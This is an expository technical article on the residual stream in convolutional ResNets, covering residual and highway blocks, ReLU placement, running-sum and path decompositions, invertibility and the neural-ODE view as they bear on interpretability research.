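# The residual stream in convolutional networks: where features are computed, kept and read out across depth

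## Convolutional networks, residual blocks and the residual stream

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that passes an image through a long series of filtering steps, called layers, to produce an answer about it, most often the name of the object in the image. A residual network, or ResNet, is a convolutional network whose layers are arranged in small groups called *residual blocks*. Each block computes a correction and adds it to the representation it received, rather than replacing that representation. The running total that passes from block to block is the *residual stream*. A network without these additions is a *plain* network.

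He, Zhang and colleagues introduced the design in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* in December 2015 to make networks easier to train, and won that year's contest on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The design is also useful to people who study how networks work, because each block receives earlier results only through the stream and puts its output back into the stream. A researcher who wants to know what a network has computed about an image by some depth can therefore look at one array of numbers, and can edit that array to see what changes.

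### One image through ResNet-18

ResNet-18 has 18 layers with weights: one convolution at the start, sixteen more in eight blocks, and a classifier at the end. Its input is a colour image, stored as a tensor (an array of numbers) of shape 224×224×3, with one grid of pixel values each for red, green and blue.

The first layer is a convolution. A filter, here a 7×7 window of weights for each colour, slides over the image. At every position the layer multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. For filter $k$, leaving out a constant,

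$$y_k(i,j)=\sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w_{k,c}(u,v)\;x_c(i+u,\;j+v),$$

where $x_c$ is the $c$-th input grid and $w_{k,c}$ is the part of the filter that applies to it. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner responds to it everywhere. Each filter produces its own grid of responses, a *channel*, and the first layer has 64 of them. The filter moves two pixels at a time, which makes each grid 112×112.

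Next, batch normalisation shifts and rescales each channel using the mean and spread of its values over a batch of training images, then applies a learned scale and offset. After training, these statistics are fixed, so the step only multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. A ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, then sets every negative number to zero. Without a nonlinear step, any stack of convolutions would amount to a single linear map. Finally, max pooling keeps the largest value in each 3×3 window, again in steps of two, and leaves a 56×56×64 tensor. Shrinking the grid this way is called *downsampling*.

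The blocks come next, grouped into four *stages*. Within a stage, every block works on a tensor of the same shape. At the start of each stage after the first, a convolution with a stride of two halves the height and width, and the number of channels doubles.

| Position in the network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Receptive field in ResNet-18 (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112×112×64 | 112×112×64 | 7 |
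| Max pooling | 56×56×64 | 56×56×64 | 11 |
| Stage 1 | 56×56×64, 2 blocks | 56×56×256, 3 blocks | 43 |
| Stage 2 | 28×28×128, 2 blocks | 28×28×512, 4 blocks | 99 |
| Stage 3 | 14×14×256, 2 blocks | 14×14×1024, 6 blocks | 211 |
| Stage 4 | 7×7×512, 2 blocks | 7×7×2048, 3 blocks | 435 |

After stage 4, the network averages each channel over its 49 positions, which leaves 512 numbers in ResNet-18 and 2,048 in ResNet-50. A final linear layer turns these into scores for the 1,000 classes.

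The *receptive field* of a value is the patch of the image that can influence it. The figures in the table are upper limits, calculated from the filter sizes and step lengths. The stream also carries earlier values forward, so one number in it can mix contributions from patches of quite different sizes. By the end of stage 4 the receptive field is wider than the image. Downsampling causes much of this widening, but *Full-Resolution Residual Networks for Semantic Segmentation in Street Scenes* (Pohlen, Hermans and colleagues, 2016) points out that networks that pool heavily are good at recognising what is in a scene and bad at locating it to the pixel. The tensor also gets smaller. In ResNet-18 the stream holds 200,704 numbers in stage 1, and this count halves at each later stage to reach 25,088 in stage 4, a sixth of the count in the original image.

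### The degradation problem

Residual connections were introduced because adding layers to a plain network past a certain depth made it worse. Error rose even on the training images, so overfitting could not explain this. On ImageNet, He and colleagues found that a 34-layer plain network had higher training error than an 18-layer one throughout training, and ended with 28.54% validation error against 27.94%. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, a 56-layer plain network had higher error than a 20-layer one, and a 110-layer one never got below 60% error.

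The 34-layer network should be able to match the 18-layer one, because the trained 18-layer network with sixteen added layers that only copy their input would have exactly the same error. A good solution therefore exists, but training fails to find it. He and colleagues doubted that the cause was vanishing gradients (training signals that shrink to nothing on the way back through the layers), because batch normalisation kept the gradients at a healthy size. Training for three times as long did not help either, and they left the cause open.

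*Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, July 2015) had reported the same problem on handwritten digits. Plain networks with 10 and 20 layers trained very well, but those with 50 and 100 layers did much worse.

Adding shortcuts, which required no extra parameters, reversed the order on ImageNet, with 25.03% error for the 34-layer network and 27.88% for the 18-layer one. The 18-layer error is nearly the same as without shortcuts. ResNet-18, which interpretability researchers often use because it is small, trains faster with shortcuts but hardly needs them to reach its accuracy. Preventing degradation is therefore not the main function of its residual stream.

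Residual connections did not remove the problem entirely. In experiments on simplified plain and residual networks in *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019), going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss about 3.5 times worse in the plain network and about 1.5 times worse in the residual one.

### From the plain layer to the residual block

A plain layer replaces its input $x$ with a transformed version:

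$$y = H(x).$$

In May 2015 Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, proposed a layer that can also let its input through:

$$y = H(x)\cdot T(x) + x\cdot\bigl(1-T(x)\bigr),\qquad T(x)=\sigma(W_T^{\top}x+b_T).$$

The dot means multiplication entry by entry, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $T$ is the *transform gate* and $1-T$ the *carry gate*. Where $T$ is near 0 the layer copies its input, and where $T$ is near 1 it behaves as a plain layer. The gates depend on $x$, so the mixture can differ from one image to the next. Srivastava and colleagues initialized $b_T$ to a negative value such as −1 or −3 so that each layer at first passes on most of its input unchanged, which lets a network of a hundred layers begin to learn.

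The residual block of December 2015 has no gates:

$$y = F(x) + x,\qquad F(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x).$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ stand for convolutions, each with its batch normalisation. To make this block copy its input, training only has to push $F$ towards zero, which is much easier than getting a stack of nonlinear layers to reproduce its own input. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, describe the residual block as a highway layer with both gates fixed at one. A highway layer can drop the old value by closing its carry gate, but a residual block cannot, so it can remove something from the stream only by adding its negative.

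At the start of a new stage, $x$ and $F(x)$ have different shapes, so they cannot be added directly. This is usually fixed with a *projection shortcut*, $y = F(x) + W_s x$, where $W_s$ is a learned 1×1 convolution. ResNet-18 has three of these, and ResNet-50 has a fourth at the start of stage 1, where 64 channels become 256. In these blocks, the shortcut also transforms $x$, so the input is not carried forward unchanged. He et al. found that projections were useful but not essential. The 34-layer network had 25.03% error when the missing channels were padded with zeros and 24.52% with projections.

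ResNet-50 also uses a different $F$, the *bottleneck*. In stage 1, a 1×1 convolution reduces 256 channels to 64, a 3×3 convolution processes those 64 channels, and another 1×1 convolution restores 256. The stream is four times as wide as the layers inside the block.

### Adding and concatenating

Networks commonly combine features from different layers by adding them or by concatenating them as separate channels. Inception, described in *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), runs filters of several sizes in parallel on the same input and concatenates their outputs. Its first module joins 64 channels from 1×1 filters, 128 from 3×3 filters, 32 from 5×5 filters and 32 from a pooling path into one tensor of 256 channels.

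DenseNet, which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, introduced in August 2016, concatenates across depth. Each layer receives the outputs of every earlier layer in its part of the network:

$$x_l = H_l\bigl([x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{l-1}]\bigr).$$

If every layer produces $k$ new channels and the first input has $k_0$ channels, layer $l$ receives $k_0 + k(l-1)$ channels. Because the input grows with depth, DenseNet layers are narrow, sometimes adding only 12 channels each. A residual stage keeps the same width however many blocks it has.

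Because the stream has constant width, blocks add their contributions to the same channels. If a channel holds 5 at some position, that may be 2 plus 3 or 7 minus 2, and the next block receives only the 5. In *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity*, the journal version of the DenseNet paper, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue that summation in ResNets may cancel useful features, because the two terms cannot be recovered exactly from their sum. This limits the next layer, but a researcher can use software to record each term before the addition. Concatenation does not preserve everything permanently either, because the transition layers between DenseNet's dense blocks mix the channels and usually halve their number.

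### Where the ReLU sits

In the 2015 design a ReLU follows the addition. With $x_l$ for the stream before block $l$, this *post-activation* block is

$$x_{l+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(x_l + F(x_l)\bigr).$$

Three months later He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moved batch normalisation and ReLU to the front of the branch. In the resulting *pre-activation* block nothing touches the sum:

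$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{BN}(x_l))\bigr).$$

The change helped mainly in very deep networks. On CIFAR-10 the error of a 110-layer network fell from 6.61% to 6.37%, and that of a 1,001-layer network from 7.61% to 4.92%. On ImageNet a 152-layer network improved by only 0.2 percentage points. He and colleagues noticed that the ReLU does little harm in shallower networks because, after some training, the sum is mostly above zero, where the ReLU leaves it unchanged.

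The same paper tested other changes to the shortcut in the 110-layer network, and all of them raised the error. Scaling both the shortcut and the branch by a half raised it to 12.35%, and putting a 1×1 convolution on every shortcut raised it to 12.22%. The best network with highway-style gates on both paths had an error of 8.70%. The convolutional shortcut could have learned to copy its input, so its higher error came from difficulty in training rather than a limit on what the network could express.

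The placement of the ReLU affects how the stream can be interpreted. In a post-activation network, the ReLU sets negative values in the sum to zero, so each block's output is zero or positive. In a pre-activation network, the stream can hold both positive and negative values, and within a stage it equals the starting state plus everything added since. ConvNeXt, a 2022 design that borrows from transformers, also keeps normalisation and activation on the branch and does not alter the sum. But downsampling layers with no shortcut around them separate its stages, so the stream starts afresh three times. The standard ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are post-activation networks, so findings from them may not carry over to the newer designs.

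### Input, write and output

A block has three measurement points. Its *input* is the stream entering the block, its *write* is the tensor $F(x_l)$ just before the addition, and its *output* is the stream after the addition and any ReLU that follows. Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, uses the same three points and calls them I, B and O.

Subtracting a block's input from its output gives the block's write in a pre-activation network, but it can give the wrong value in a post-activation network, where a ReLU follows the addition. Suppose a channel arrives at 0.8 and the block writes −1.1. The sum is −0.3, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the subtraction gives −0.8 and understates the size of the write.

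In blocks with a projection shortcut, "input" could mean the stream before or after the projection. Longon uses the stream after the projection and its batch normalisation, where it has the same shape as the write, so the two can be compared channel by channel.

### Where the name came from

"Residual stream" is now mostly a term from research on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues made it standard there in December 2021 with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A transformer keeps a vector for each piece of text, and every layer adds its result to that vector. Elhage and colleagues described the sum as a communication channel that does no processing itself, and that layers "read" from and "write" to. They traced the idea back to highway networks, ResNets and the LSTM, an older recurrent design, but noted that ResNets,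 unlike transformers, have nonlinear functions on the stream or wherever a layer reads from it.

The phrase "residual stream" predates 2021 and began in vision. In March 2016, Targ, Almeida and Lyman raised the concern in *Resnet in Resnet* that identity shortcuts accumulate features from many levels, including early ones that later layers no longer need. They built a network with two parallel tracks, a "residual stream" with shortcuts and a "transient stream" without them, where old information could drop out. That November, Pohlen and colleagues used the phrase for a full-resolution track beside a "pooling stream". In both cases, the phrase referred to one of two tracks in a specific architecture. Also in 2016, Huang and colleagues described the layers of ordinary networks in terms of reading and writing. Vision researchers later adopted from transformer research the practice of studying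 the running sum in its own right, and by 2024 Longon was applying it to ResNet-18.

### Present, accessible, used

The claim that the stream after stage 2 "contains" the fact that a photograph shows a lion can mean three things. The information may be *present*, meaning that some procedure, however complicated, could recover it from the stream's values. It may be *accessible*, meaning that a simple decoder can read it off. The usual decoder is a *linear probe*, a linear classifier or regression trained on the frozen layer. Or the information may be *used*, meaning that changing it would change the network's output. Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for another.

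A theorem limits what can be present. Mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The *data processing inequality* concerns a chain $X \to Y \to Z$, in which $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$. It states that

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y).$$

Let $X$ be the image, $Y$ the output of one block and $Z$ the output of the next. $Z$ is a function of $Y$, so it can contain no more information about $X$ than $Y$ does. It also can't contain more information about the class than $Y$ does, because the layers have access to the label only through the image. For the same reason, no layer's output contains more information about the class than the image does.

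The chain has to be unbroken, however, and a residual block breaks it because the block's output depends on the shortcut as well as on the inner convolutions. The output can therefore hold more information about the image than the layer just before the addition. In a residual network, all the information must pass through the stream, but not through every layer as it must in a plain network.

How, then, can the class become easier to read with depth? Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, answer with a picture of a lion beside the same image file printed out as raw code. The printout has more information in it, but only the picture would help anyone get away in time. A smaller example shows the mechanism. Take two bits, $a$ and $b$, and ask whether they differ. No linear formula with a threshold can answer that from $a$ and $b$ directly.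 Now compute two ReLU units:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1).$$

The answer is now easier to read out, as $h_1-2h_2$, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The layer has lost some information about the input, since $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ give the same $h_1$ and $h_2$. If all four inputs are equally likely, the input carries 2 bits of information and the layer's output carries 1.5.

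A classifier's last layer is linear, so training pushes the network to make the class linearly readable by that point. The training objective doesn't directly require this of the middle layers, yet Alain and Bengio's linear probes improved almost steadily with depth in ResNet-50.

A probe does not show whether the network uses the information it finds. The overall brightness of a photograph might be easy to read from stage 2 and make no difference to the predicted class. Conversely, a linear probe early in the network predicts the class poorly, even though later layers need the information there to compute it. Testing whether the network uses some information requires an intervention. In an early example from 2015, Srivastava and colleagues set all the transform gates of one layer in a trained highway network to zero, so that the layer only copied its input, and measured how much the error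 rose.

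## What the architecture alone implies

Some properties of the residual stream follow from the network's architecture, whatever weights it learns. They explain why researchers often measure at a block's output, and they limit what those measurements can show.

### The stream as a running sum

Take one stage of a pre-activation network, where nothing touches the stream after an addition. Block $l$ computes $x_{l+1}=x_l+F_l(x_l)$, and the next block adds its own write to that:

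$$x_{l+2}=x_l+F_l(x_l)+F_{l+1}(x_{l+1}).$$

Repeating the substitution up to any later point $L$ in the stage gives the formula that He and colleagues derived in their 2016 paper on pre-activation blocks:

$$x_L=x_l+\sum_{i=l}^{L-1}F_i(x_i).$$

With $l=0$, the final state of the stage is its initial state plus the sum of all the writes. If we ignore normalisation and ReLUs, the corresponding state in a plain network is a product of weight matrices applied to the input, which does not split into a separate contribution from each layer.

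The formula is exact, and each term $F_i(x_i)$ is the amount that block $i$ added for this image. Removing block $i$ would change the final state by a different amount, because later blocks' writes depend on their inputs, which include every earlier write.

A matching formula holds for training signals. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Its gradient with respect to $x_l$ lists how fast the loss changes as each number in that state changes. Applying the chain rule to the sum gives

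$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{E}}{\partial x_l}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{E}}{\partial x_L}\left(I+\frac{\partial}{\partial x_l}\sum_{i=l}^{L-1}F_i(x_i)\right),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The identity term carries the gradient from the end of the stage straight back to block $l$, and the other term passes through the branches. He and colleagues argue that the two are unlikely to cancel, since the branch term would have to equal −1 for every image in a training batch. Even if all the weights are tiny, the identity term remains. In a plain network every layer multiplies the gradient by its weights, so tiny weights shrink it towards zero.

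The same algebra explains why scaled shortcuts performed poorly. If every shortcut multiplies its input by $\lambda$, the identity term becomes $\lambda$ raised to the number of blocks. The 110-layer network in the experiments has 54 blocks, so $\lambda=0.5$ leaves about $6\times10^{-17}$ of the direct signal, and $\lambda=1.1$ would amplify it about 170 times. That network had a ReLU after each addition, so the formula is only approximate.

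In a trained network, adding a small vector $\delta$ to $x_l$ changes the loss by roughly the dot product of $\delta$ with the gradient at $x_l$. This estimate includes both the effect of $\delta$ carried directly along the shortcuts and the effect of the changes it causes in the outputs of all later blocks.

### Routes through the network

The running sum hides how the writes depend on one another. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, made the dependence visible by substituting each state into the next. For three blocks with branches $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$,

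$$x_3=x_0+f_1(x_0)+f_2\bigl(x_0+f_1(x_0)\bigr)+f_3\Bigl(x_0+f_1(x_0)+f_2\bigl(x_0+f_1(x_0)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

At each block, a signal can go through the branch or along the shortcut, so three blocks have $2^3=8$ routes from input to output, and $n$ blocks have $2^n$. ResNet-18 has 256 routes and ResNet-50 has 65,536. Most routes are of medium length. In a network with 54 blocks, more than 95% of them pass through 19 to 35 branches.

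Three residual blocks give $2^3 = 8$ paths through the diagram, but the formula for $x_3$ has only four terms. The branch $f_3$ processes its summed input as a whole, and for a nonlinear function $f_3(a+b)$ is generally not equal to $f_3(a)+f_3(b)$. Suppose a branch computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$, and its input $z$ consists of 0.7 from the initial state and 0.7 from an earlier write. The branch outputs 0.4, but it would output 0 if given either part alone. Nothing in the architecture determines how to divide the 0.4 between the two paths, so the $2^n$ paths are not $2^n$ separate contributions to the output.

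If the branches were linear, with matrices $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$, every route would have its own term:

$$\begin{aligned}x_3&=(I+A_3)(I+A_2)(I+A_1)x_0\\&=x_0+A_1x_0+A_2x_0+A_3x_0\\&\quad+A_2A_1x_0+A_3A_1x_0+A_3A_2x_0+A_3A_2A_1x_0.\end{aligned}$$

Real blocks behave linearly for very small changes around a given image, with the branch's Jacobian $J_i$, the matrix of its partial derivatives, in place of $A_i$. A tiny change $\Delta$ at the start becomes $(I+J_n)\cdots(I+J_1)\Delta$ at the end, and this product expands into a sum of $2^n$ terms, one for each route through the blocks. Routes are therefore additive parts of a gradient, but not of the state itself. *Residual Alignment* (Li and Papyan, 2024) studies these Jacobians in trained ResNets.

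Veit and colleagues measured gradients along single routes in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They sent the gradient back from the output through the branches of $k$ randomly chosen blocks and along the shortcuts of all the others. Its size fell roughly exponentially with $k$. After weighting by the number of routes of each length, they found that most of the gradient came from routes only 10 to 34 layers deep. They compared the network to an ensemble, a group of separate models whose answers are averaged, partly because it tolerated the deletion of single blocks. The comparison is loose, as they acknowledge. Unlike separate models, the routes of a ResNet share weights and mix inside every nonlinear branch.

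### Where the simple sum fails

Standard ResNets do not satisfy even the running-sum formula, because a ReLU follows each addition. Suppose one channel at one image position starts at 2.0, and three blocks write +1.5, −4.0 and +1.0. The running sum is 0.5, but the channel ends at 1.0 because the ReLU after the second block raises −0.5 to 0.

| | Start | After +1.5 | After −4.0 | After +1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
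| No ReLU after the addition | 2.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU after each addition | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

Without the ReLU, the channel ends at the sum of its starting value and its writes. With the ReLU, it ends at 1.0, and the 2.0 and the 1.5 can't be recovered from that value. Given the same writes, any starting value between 0 and 2.5 would also have produced 1.0. Other channels may still hold the lost information.

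For a single image, an exact sum is still possible. Each ReLU either passes a number on or replaces it with zero, and a researcher can record its choices as a mask $m_l$ of ones and zeros. The block then computes $x_{l+1}=m_l\odot\bigl(x_l+F_l(x_l)\bigr)$, where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Unrolling this gives

$$x_L=\Bigl(\prod_{j=l}^{L-1}m_j\Bigr)\odot x_l+\sum_{i=l}^{L-1}\Bigl(\prod_{j=i}^{L-1}m_j\Bigr)\odot F_i(x_i).$$

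In the example the masks are 1, 0 and 1, and the sum is

$$0\times2.0+0\times1.5+0\times(-4.0)+1\times1.0=1.0.$$

A write survives only where the channel stays above zero at its own addition and at every later one.

These coefficients do not measure causal effects, however. The −4.0 write has a coefficient of zero even though it erased 3.5 from the channel. Without that write, the middle mask would change and the channel would end at 4.5 instead of 1.0. The masked sum gives the exact result for one run of the network, but it can badly mispredict the result of removing a block.

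If the on-off state of every ReLU is fixed, including those inside the branches, and so is the input that max pooling selects in each window, the entire network becomes a linear function plus a constant. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (2019) describes the set of inputs that share one on-off pattern as a convex region where the same linear function applies. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) gives the function's weights and constants explicitly, with one diagonal mask matrix for each layer.

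The constants can matter a great deal. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that the output of a ReLU network at one input $x$ is exactly

$$f(x)=\nabla_x f(x)^{\top}x+\nabla_b f(x)^{\top}b,$$

where $b$ collects every constant that the network adds along the way. This includes the constants from batch normalisation, which they found are often much larger than the ordinary biases. A small case from their paper shows what goes wrong without them. The function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ equals 1 at $x=2$, but its gradient there is zero, so the whole output comes from a constant. An account that credited only the input would explain none of it.

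The ReLU after the addition has already limited interpretability research. CLIP is a family of models that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Some versions process the image with a transformer and others with a ResNet. For the transformer versions, researchers split the output into one contribution per layer. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) rules this out for the ResNet versions because of the ReLUs, and starts its own decomposition at the output of the last block. Masks allow an exact split for each image, but they differ between images. The same write to a channel may count in full for one image and not at all for another, so the per-layer contributions have no fixed relation to the output.

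The change of shape between stages causes a different problem, because a projection shortcut replaces the identity there, giving $x_{l+1}=W_sx_l+F_l(x_l)$. Since $W_s$ is linear, earlier writes still appear in the sum, but as $W_sF_i(x_i)$, with their channels mixed. A write from stage 1 of ResNet-18 goes through three such projections before the classifier. He et al. acknowledge that their formulas do not strictly hold at these blocks, but expect little harm because there are so few of them. That is reasonable for training, but interpretation is affected by even one projection, since channel 12 after it no longer corresponds to channel 12 before it.

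The projection also discards positions. It is a 1×1 filter with a stride of two, so it reads only one position in four. Information in the stream at the other positions can reach the next stage only through the branch. *FishNet* (2019) calls a convolution with no identity path or concatenation alongside it an "isolated convolution". It criticises ResNets for using these layers because they prevent gradients from passing directly between stages.

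In pre-activation networks the sum stays exact within a stage, but the same difficulty returns at the end of the network. He and colleagues put one more batch normalisation and ReLU after the last addition, before the averaging and the classifier. After training, this batch normalisation scales every write to a channel by the same fixed number, but the ReLU again needs a mask recording which values it set to zero. Layer normalisation, which ConvNeXt and most transformers use before their final layer, is harder because it divides by a spread computed from the whole state. If the other writes double that spread, a given write's contribution is halved, although the write itself has not changed. ResNet-18 has no final normalisation. Its class scores are a linear function of the last block's output, though not of the individual writes.

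### Why researchers inspect block outputs

The most basic reason to measure at a block's output is that everything the network computes afterwards depends on the image only through the state at that point. Two images that produce identical states there will therefore receive identical predictions, and copying the whole state from one image's run into another's will give exactly the first image's prediction. Plain networks have this property too. A three-layer plain network computes $f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$, so each later layer receives only the previous layer's result.

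Activations inside a residual block do not fully determine the block's output, because the shortcut bypasses them. Suppose two images produce the same values $h$ after the first convolution and ReLU of a branch, but their streams, $x$ and $x'$, differ. The rest of the branch turns $h$ into the same write $F$ for both, so the block sums, $x+F$ and $x'+F$, still differ. If a probe fails to find the class in $h$, the network may therefore still carry that information on the shortcut. This is a good reason to prefer block outputs to inner layers when asking what information remains in a ResNet, though it does not imply that a ResNet is easier to inspect than a plain network.

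Addition gives the stream a common numbering of channels within a stage, which plain layers lack. All block outputs in a stage have the same shape, and whatever a block writes to channel 12 is added to channel 12 of the stream. A plain network can also keep a constant shape over several layers, but each layer's numbering is arbitrary. Shuffling one layer's channels, and rearranging the next layer's weights to match, leaves the network's function unchanged. In a residual stage, the same shuffle would have to apply to the initial state and every write to keep the function unchanged. A researcher can therefore compare channel 12 after one block with channel 12 after another, or apply a probe trained at one depth to the stream at a different depth.

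A channel with the same number can represent different things at two depths, because a block can cancel the old value and write a new one. The architecture makes comparing a channel across depths well defined, but only measurements can show whether a feature stays in its channel.

Researchers can isolate a block's write by subtracting the block's input from its output in a pre-activation stage, or by recording the write before the addition. But subtracting that write from a later state does not give the state the network would have reached without the block. Suppose a channel starts at 2, block 1 adds 2, and block 2 adds half of whatever it receives. The channel goes from 2 to 4 to 6. Subtracting block 1's write from the final value leaves 4, but running the network without block 1 gives 3, because block 2 then adds only 1.

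Finally, block outputs are convenient to edit. In a pre-activation network, adding a vector $\delta$ to the stream after a block has the same effect as adding $\delta$ to the constant term of that block's last layer. If $x_i'$ denotes the states after the edit, the end of the stage becomes

$$x_L'=x_L+\delta+\sum_{i}\bigl[F_i(x_i')-F_i(x_i)\bigr],$$

where the sum runs over the later blocks. A constant added to a plain layer works as a bias too, but the next layer transforms it together with everything else. In a residual stage the shortcuts carry $\delta$ forward unchanged, and the later blocks add their reactions to it.

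An edit to one corner of the image acts like a bias that varies by position, whereas an ordinary convolution adds the same bias everywhere. In post-activation networks, the effect also depends on whether the edit comes before or after the ReLU. If the residual sum is −0.3, adding 0.2 before the ReLU leaves the output at 0, while adding it after the ReLU raises the output to 0.2. Subtracting after the ReLU can give the next block negative inputs, which no real image would produce.

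### When a block preserves its input

A skip connection includes the old state in the sum, and it is tempting to conclude that the network cannot lose it. But a block with $F(x)=-x$ outputs zero for every input. More generally, two states $x$ and $x'$ become indistinguishable when the branch exactly offsets the difference between them:

$$F(x')-F(x)=x-x'.$$

This can happen only if the branch's output changes by as much as its input did. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, prove that a block is invertible if its branch has a Lipschitz constant $K$ below 1. The main step is short. The shortcut keeps the two states $\|x-x'\|$ apart, and the branch can close at most $K\|x-x'\|$ of that distance, so

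$$\bigl\|(x+F(x))-(x'+F(x'))\bigr\|\ge(1-K)\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Distinct inputs therefore keep distinct outputs. To recover the input from an output $y$, Behrmann and colleagues begin with the guess $x^{(0)}=y$ and repeat

$$x^{(i+1)}=y-F\bigl(x^{(i)}\bigr).$$

For $F(x)=-x/2$ and $y=1$, the guesses 1, 1.5, 1.75, ... approach the correct input, 2. Each step multiplies the error by at most $K$.

The condition is sufficient for invertibility but not necessary. A block with $F(x)=-2x$ outputs $-x$, which is trivial to invert, although its branch has a Lipschitz constant of 2. The repeated guesses diverge for this block, so divergence does not by itself show that information has been lost. Ordinary training does not enforce the condition. Behrmann and colleagues found that unconstrained ResNets were invertible after training on handwritten digits but not after training on CIFAR-10.

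Invertibility is also a weak guarantee in practice. With $K=0.9$, one block can shrink the distance between two states by a factor of ten, and ten such blocks can shrink it by a factor of ten billion. The states would still be distinct in exact arithmetic, but the rounding errors of a real computer would be larger than the difference.

A standard ResNet can also merge inputs through the ReLU after each addition and through downsampling. From stage 2 onwards, the stream of ResNet-18 holds fewer numbers than the image. Any continuous function that maps all possible inputs of the larger size to the smaller size must give some of them the same output. The network might still keep all photographs distinct, since they make up a tiny part of the possible arrays of pixels. Merging inputs of the same class need not hurt a classifier.

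### Very deep networks as differential equations

If each block changes the stream only slightly, the state follows an almost smooth path through the network. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, make this precise by dividing every write by the number of blocks $N$:

$$x_{n+1}=x_n+\frac{1}{N}f(x_n,\theta_n),$$

where $\theta_n$ stands for the weights of block $n$. This has the form of Euler's method, which approximates the solution of a differential equation by taking many short steps. The equation is

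$$\frac{dx}{ds}=f\bigl(x(s),\theta(s)\bigr),$$

where $s$ is depth, running from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. A model defined by such an equation is a *neural ODE* (ordinary differential equation). Under the usual smoothness conditions its paths never meet, so it is invertible. If ResNets approached this limit as they got deeper, they would preserve their inputs almost by construction.

Residual networks need not approach a differential equation as they get deeper. Sander and colleagues trained a 300-layer ResNet whose paths cross, and a simple example in their paper shows why small steps are not enough. In the example, each of $N$ blocks adds $\theta_n^2/N$, and the weights $\theta_n$ alternate between +1 and −1. Each block therefore adds $1/N$, and the network adds 1 in total. The differential equation also needs weights for the depths between blocks. If these lie on straight lines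 between +1 and −1, the average of $\theta^2$ is 1/3, so the equation adds only 1/3, and the gap of 2/3 remains at any depth.

Reaching the limit this way also requires the weights to vary smoothly from block to block. Sander and colleagues prove that, with linear residual branches and a small enough initial loss, the weights of neighbouring blocks stay close during training if they start close. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) establishes the limit for nonlinear networks trained for a finite time, again from a smooth initialization. But practitioners usually draw each layer's initial weights independently, so the weights don't vary smoothly. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) shows that independent weights can instead lead to a stochastic differential equation, in which random perturbations accumulate with depth.

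Experiments on trained networks give little support to the view that residual networks approximate a smooth differential equation. *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (Cohen, Cont and colleagues, 2021) examined how trained weights change as networks get deeper. Depending on details such as the smoothness of the activation function, it found a different differential equation from the usual one, a stochastic equation or neither. Sander and colleagues tried to save memory in training by recomputing earlier states from later ones, which works only when the steps are small. The method failed for ResNet-101 on ImageNet. For networks such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which have few blocks and no factor of $1/N$, the differential equation is best treated as an analogy.

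More recent theory reaches a differential equation without smooth initial weights. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, study networks whose blocks are two-layer perceptrons, meaning two weight matrices with a smooth activation function between them. The stream has $D$ numbers, each block has $M$ inner units, and there are $L$ blocks:

$$h_l=h_{l-1}+\frac{1}{LM}\,V_l\,\rho\!\left(\frac{1}{D}U_l^{\top}h_{l-1}\right).$$

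The initial weights of neighbouring blocks are unrelated, but each unit contributes so little that the random differences between units average out. In experiments, the network's outputs approached the limit faster than its hidden states did, and a formula has been conjectured for the faster rate.

Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets*, have since proved that the output error is at most of the conjectured order when $D$ is fixed. Their blocks are also two-layer perceptrons with smooth activations, and the result covers a fixed number of training steps with a convex loss. For normally distributed initial weights, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the distances from the limit are at most

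$$\text{hidden states: }\ \frac1L+\sqrt{\frac{D}{LM}},\qquad\qquad \text{outputs: }\ \frac1L+\frac{1}{\sqrt{LM}}+\frac{D}{LM}.$$

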